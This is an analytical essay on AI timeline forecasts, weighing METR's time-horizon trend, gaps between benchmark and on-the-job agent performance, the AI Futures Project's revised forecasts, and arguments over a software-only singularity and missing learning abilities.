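*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Without a bigger budget, a laboratory that spends 1% of its computing power on reinforcement learning can multiply that fiftyfold, but one that already spends half can only double it. The analysis still gives a median of three years to AGI.

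Recent forecasts of the horizon itself have not been far off. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But the confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and November's figure of 27 hours is close to her first guess. The November tasks are harder, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

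Getting from a horizon of 2,000 hours to AGI takes several more assumptions:

- *Other work follows the same trend.* METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at areas such as self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but very different horizons. A field with a horizon 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at the recent pace or nearly four at the old one.
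- *Messy work is only a little harder.* METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole result.
- *Reliability keeps up.* An employee who failed at half of their assignments wouldn't last long. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80% success, but hasn't measured horizons at 99%.
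- *Long tasks need nothing that short ones don't.* A person who spends a year on a project learns a great deal along the way, and current models retain little of what they learn unless they write it down.

The first three could delay AGI by years if the trends run in parallel. The last could stop the line altogether.

### Whether the test resembles real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. The obvious check is to compare the chart with data on what agents do on the job, which companies have begun to publish.

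OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for agents working on the company's own research. Naam estimates from benchmark scores that the leading models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. For real tasks, OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9, so the benchmark-based estimate is 133 and 177 times as long. These ratios fall to 33 and 41 after adjusting for the fact that the companies weren't measuring the very best models.

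Naam responds to a criticism that some real tasks are impossible. This could greatly affect horizons measured at 80% success. If one task in five fails because somebody had a bad idea or the agent lacked permission, even the most capable agent can't do better than 80% overall, and its 80% horizon is zero.

The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. Without help, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Their 50% horizon was therefore probably a few hours at most, roughly a tenth of METR's top figure. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the recent pace. Results varied widely by task, however. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

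Naam also found that from June to October, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend implied. This is more damaging to short forecasts than his other finding, because a constant gap would only delay the predicted dates, whereas a widening one means that the benchmark is measuring something other than usefulness at work. Four months at one company isn't long enough to be sure whether the gap is constant or widening.

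Other evidence also suggests that the trend is fastest where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, a task in METR's November update.

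### Problems with the ruler

Lewis (2026) makes the more basic objection in *General capability* that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming wherever you start. A test can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. In making scientific breakthroughs, for example, raising the success rate from 0% to 1% may matter more than raising it from 50% to 60%. Lewis concludes that claims such as "AI is improving exponentially" lack a proper scale.

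A forecaster can reply that the choice of scale doesn't affect the predicted date. Horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours grow exponentially in hours and linearly in doublings, but if the pattern continues, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours on the same day either way. This reply works for forecasting METR's own measure, but it doesn't establish how many hours on METR's test would amount to AGI, and Lewis's objection seems right on that point.

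The choice of scale also affects which way of extending the trend looks natural. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves with its data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted far better. A hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a finite date, might still be correct eventually, because someone who can manage a one-year project can often manage a two-year one.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AIs to test whether multiplying task length by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If AIs improved steadily, their time horizon would therefore grow quickly up to about 30 minutes and then more slowly. But the time horizon had already reached about an hour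 by March 2025, so this effect can't explain the rapid growth since then.

Errors in the human times have a fairly small effect on the forecasts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts, small samples and guessed times, and the doubling time changed by at most 10%. A plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, which at the recent pace would move each date in the table above by about four months. METR may have used better people for harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too, but this has not been tested.

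### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, builds its forecasts on a simulation of AI research. The simulation has four main stages:

1. *Effective compute grows.* This combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. If a company uses ten times as much computing power, and better methods make each unit go three times as far, effective compute rises thirtyfold.
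2. *AI becomes an automated coder.* At this point a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute this requires.
3. *Automated research feeds back.* AI writes the code for experiments and gets better at choosing which to run. Methods improve faster, so effective compute grows faster. New methods usually help only after the company trains another model, which limits the speed.
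4. *AI overtakes the experts.* A superhuman AI researcher is one good enough that a company would prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" beats leading experts at virtually every mental task, so it would meet most definitions of AGI.

The team originally used time horizons to set the threshold in stage 2. By August it also used revenue and "coding uplift", meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and thought an automated coder would require an uplift of about 20. He assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. That difference has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. If uplift had been 1.2 in August, the same calculation would give 33 months, or May 2029.

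The forecasts moved a lot during the year:

| 2026 | Main change | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January | First version of the model | Automated coder: median late 2029 |
| April | Faster growth in time horizons and a lower threshold | Automated coder: median mid-2028 |
| August | Uplift and revenue added | Superhuman AI researcher: 50% before 2029 |
| November | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 |

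*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April revision. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He based this lower threshold on judgement rather than measurement, and with a four-month doubling time it brings the date forward by about six months.

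November's revision was bigger. Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates for Anthropic to mean that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The team then tried several ways of dating the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
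| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much each gain in benchmark scores speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the authors now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. These forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI development.

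The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them draw on Anthropic's data. The last row also keeps only runs that were very unlikely under the model. When something with a 4% chance happens, it may be bad luck, or the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues suspect their model was wrong but haven't settled on why. If it was wrong about how research speeds up, its February date deserves little weight.

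Other people revised their forecasts too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions to METR's assessment. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These revisions aren't independent evidence, because many were prompted by the same heavily redacted METR report.

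### The case for a long wait

People who expect a longer wait can accept METR's measurements and still doubt the rest of the argument, partly because models lack abilities that jobs require. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all office work, because its weak basic learning abilities limit its productivity.

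Real-world experience is also scarce. A model can find out within minutes whether its solution to a coding problem works, while a business decision may take three months to succeed or fail. If a model needed 100,000 attempts to learn to make such decisions well, it would need 25,000 years of business experience. Running attempts in parallel would shorten the wait, but thousands of businesses would have to let the model make decisions for them. A simulation would help only if it modeled customers and competitors accurately, and building one that does may be as hard as the original problem. This constraint disappears if models can learn from far fewer attempts, as people do.

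Physical work has the same shortage of data, and it also requires building robots. Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed, though repairing a roof is much harder. Whether slow progress in physical work delays AGI depends on the definition, since the AI Futures milestones cover only mental work. But physical work can still delay an AI that does research, because people have to build its chip factories and power stations.

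Even a capable system takes time to change the economy. In 1899, seventeen years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half, partly because owners had to redesign their factories to get the full benefit. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu similarly said that extra horsepower was only one of many interdependent changes in the Industrial Revolution. Slow adoption is a good argument for late dates on growth in output or employment, but a weak one for late dates on AGI itself, except that slow sales would leave companies with less money for chips.

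The remaining reason is disagreement over a "software-only singularity", a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving AI methods while the stock of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Erdil considers this his main disagreement with Kokotajlo. The loop would have to continue through many powers of ten of improvement before it died out, and it might produce ten years of progress in six months.

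Whether this happens depends on how fast ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling in the efficiency of AI software takes 1.4 times as much research effort as the last, but also lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling then takes 1.4/2 = 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, even an endless series of doublings would take only 6/(1 − 0.7) = 20 months, so progress would keep accelerating until it met some physical limit.

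Suppose experiments also need chips, so that doubling the researchers raises useful effort by a factor of only about 1.4. If each doubling requires 1.4 times the effort of the last, it takes the same amount of time, and progress continues at a steady pace. If each doubling requires three times the effort, progress slows whether or not experiments need chips. Whether the forecast is an explosion or an ordinary trend therefore depends on modest differences in two numbers that nobody has measured well.

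METR's assessment is only partly relevant to those numbers. Davidson now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow. He also points out that some of the recent acceleration came from AI progress getting easier, as when reinforcement learning began to work well. Such advances help human and AI researchers alike, but nobody can count on another one.

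### How a modest disagreement becomes thirteen years

In his introduction to the podcast, Patel puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20% for Erdil and over 50% for Kokotajlo. In the conversation, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity over the next three years, until November 2029. Patel therefore used the top of Erdil's range and an earlier deadline. Kokotajlo was also more cautious than "expects superintelligence next year" suggests. He called full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027, said it might take until 2028 or 2029, and thought progress would then probably accelerate a lot.

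According to Patel, the two agreed that their probabilities didn't differ hugely. Their dates are much further apart because a median can jump when a probability passes 50%. Suppose two forecasters agree about everything except the chance of a rapid feedback loop. AGI arrives before 2030 if the loop happens, and is equally likely to arrive at any time from 2030 to 2050 if it doesn't.

A forecaster who gives the loop a 55% chance has a median before 2030. A forecaster who gives it 20% puts the other 80% on the slow path, and needs 30 percentage points of that to reach the median. If the slow path's probability is spread evenly from 2030 to 2050, the median falls 37.5% of the way through, in mid-2037. If it is spread evenly from 2030 to 2090, the median is 2052. The two forecasters could be looking at the same evidence and still be more than two decades apart, because one median comes from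 the fast path and the other from the slow path.

### Where the instinct-like bound comes in

Each forecast contains a view about what current systems can't do, though none includes "instinct" as an explicit variable. Extrapolating METR's line assumes that its tasks leave out nothing essential. If models can't retain and build on what they learn, the line should bend at task lengths where people rely on that ability. It might also keep rising while jobs that depend on lasting learning stay out of reach, because METR's tasks suit a system that starts each one fresh.

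In the AI Futures model, the bound would affect the threshold for an automated coder and the growth of research judgement. When Kokotajlo shortened the horizon from three years to one, he was in effect deciding that less was missing than he had thought. The team admits it's unclear whether *any* finite horizon would be enough, which is one reason it now gives more weight to uplift. But measuring uplift on today's coding work might not capture the same ability either.

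Kokotajlo grants that current systems have serious limitations, including their need for far more data than people. He expects these to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has automated AI research, so he could accept something like step 5 of the argument and still reject step 6. Patel has moved in the same direction. In 2025 he cited poor learning on the job as a reason to doubt that AGI was near. In November 2026 he still considered it a real weakness but expected superintelligence by 2030. Erdil's 2040 median requires only that removing the limitations takes a lot of computing power, data and time, not that they are permanent.

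If the bound is real but removable, the forecast depends on how long a fix will take to find. Suppose a single ability is missing and researchers have a 10% chance of finding the fix each year. The median wait is 6.6 years, since 0.9^6.6 is about one half. If three separate abilities are missing and researchers work on all of them at once, the median wait for the last fix is 15 years. Searching three times as fast cuts these waits to 2.2 and 5 years.

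AI could speed up the search that much only if systems that lack the missing ability can help find it. That is plausible if the fix is a clever combination of known methods, which current models are good at finding, but less so if it needs a new concept or experiments that take months no matter who designs them. With these invented numbers, someone who thinks one ability is missing and expects AI to triple the pace would put the median in early 2029, while someone who thinks three are missing and expects no speedup from AI would put it in late 2041.
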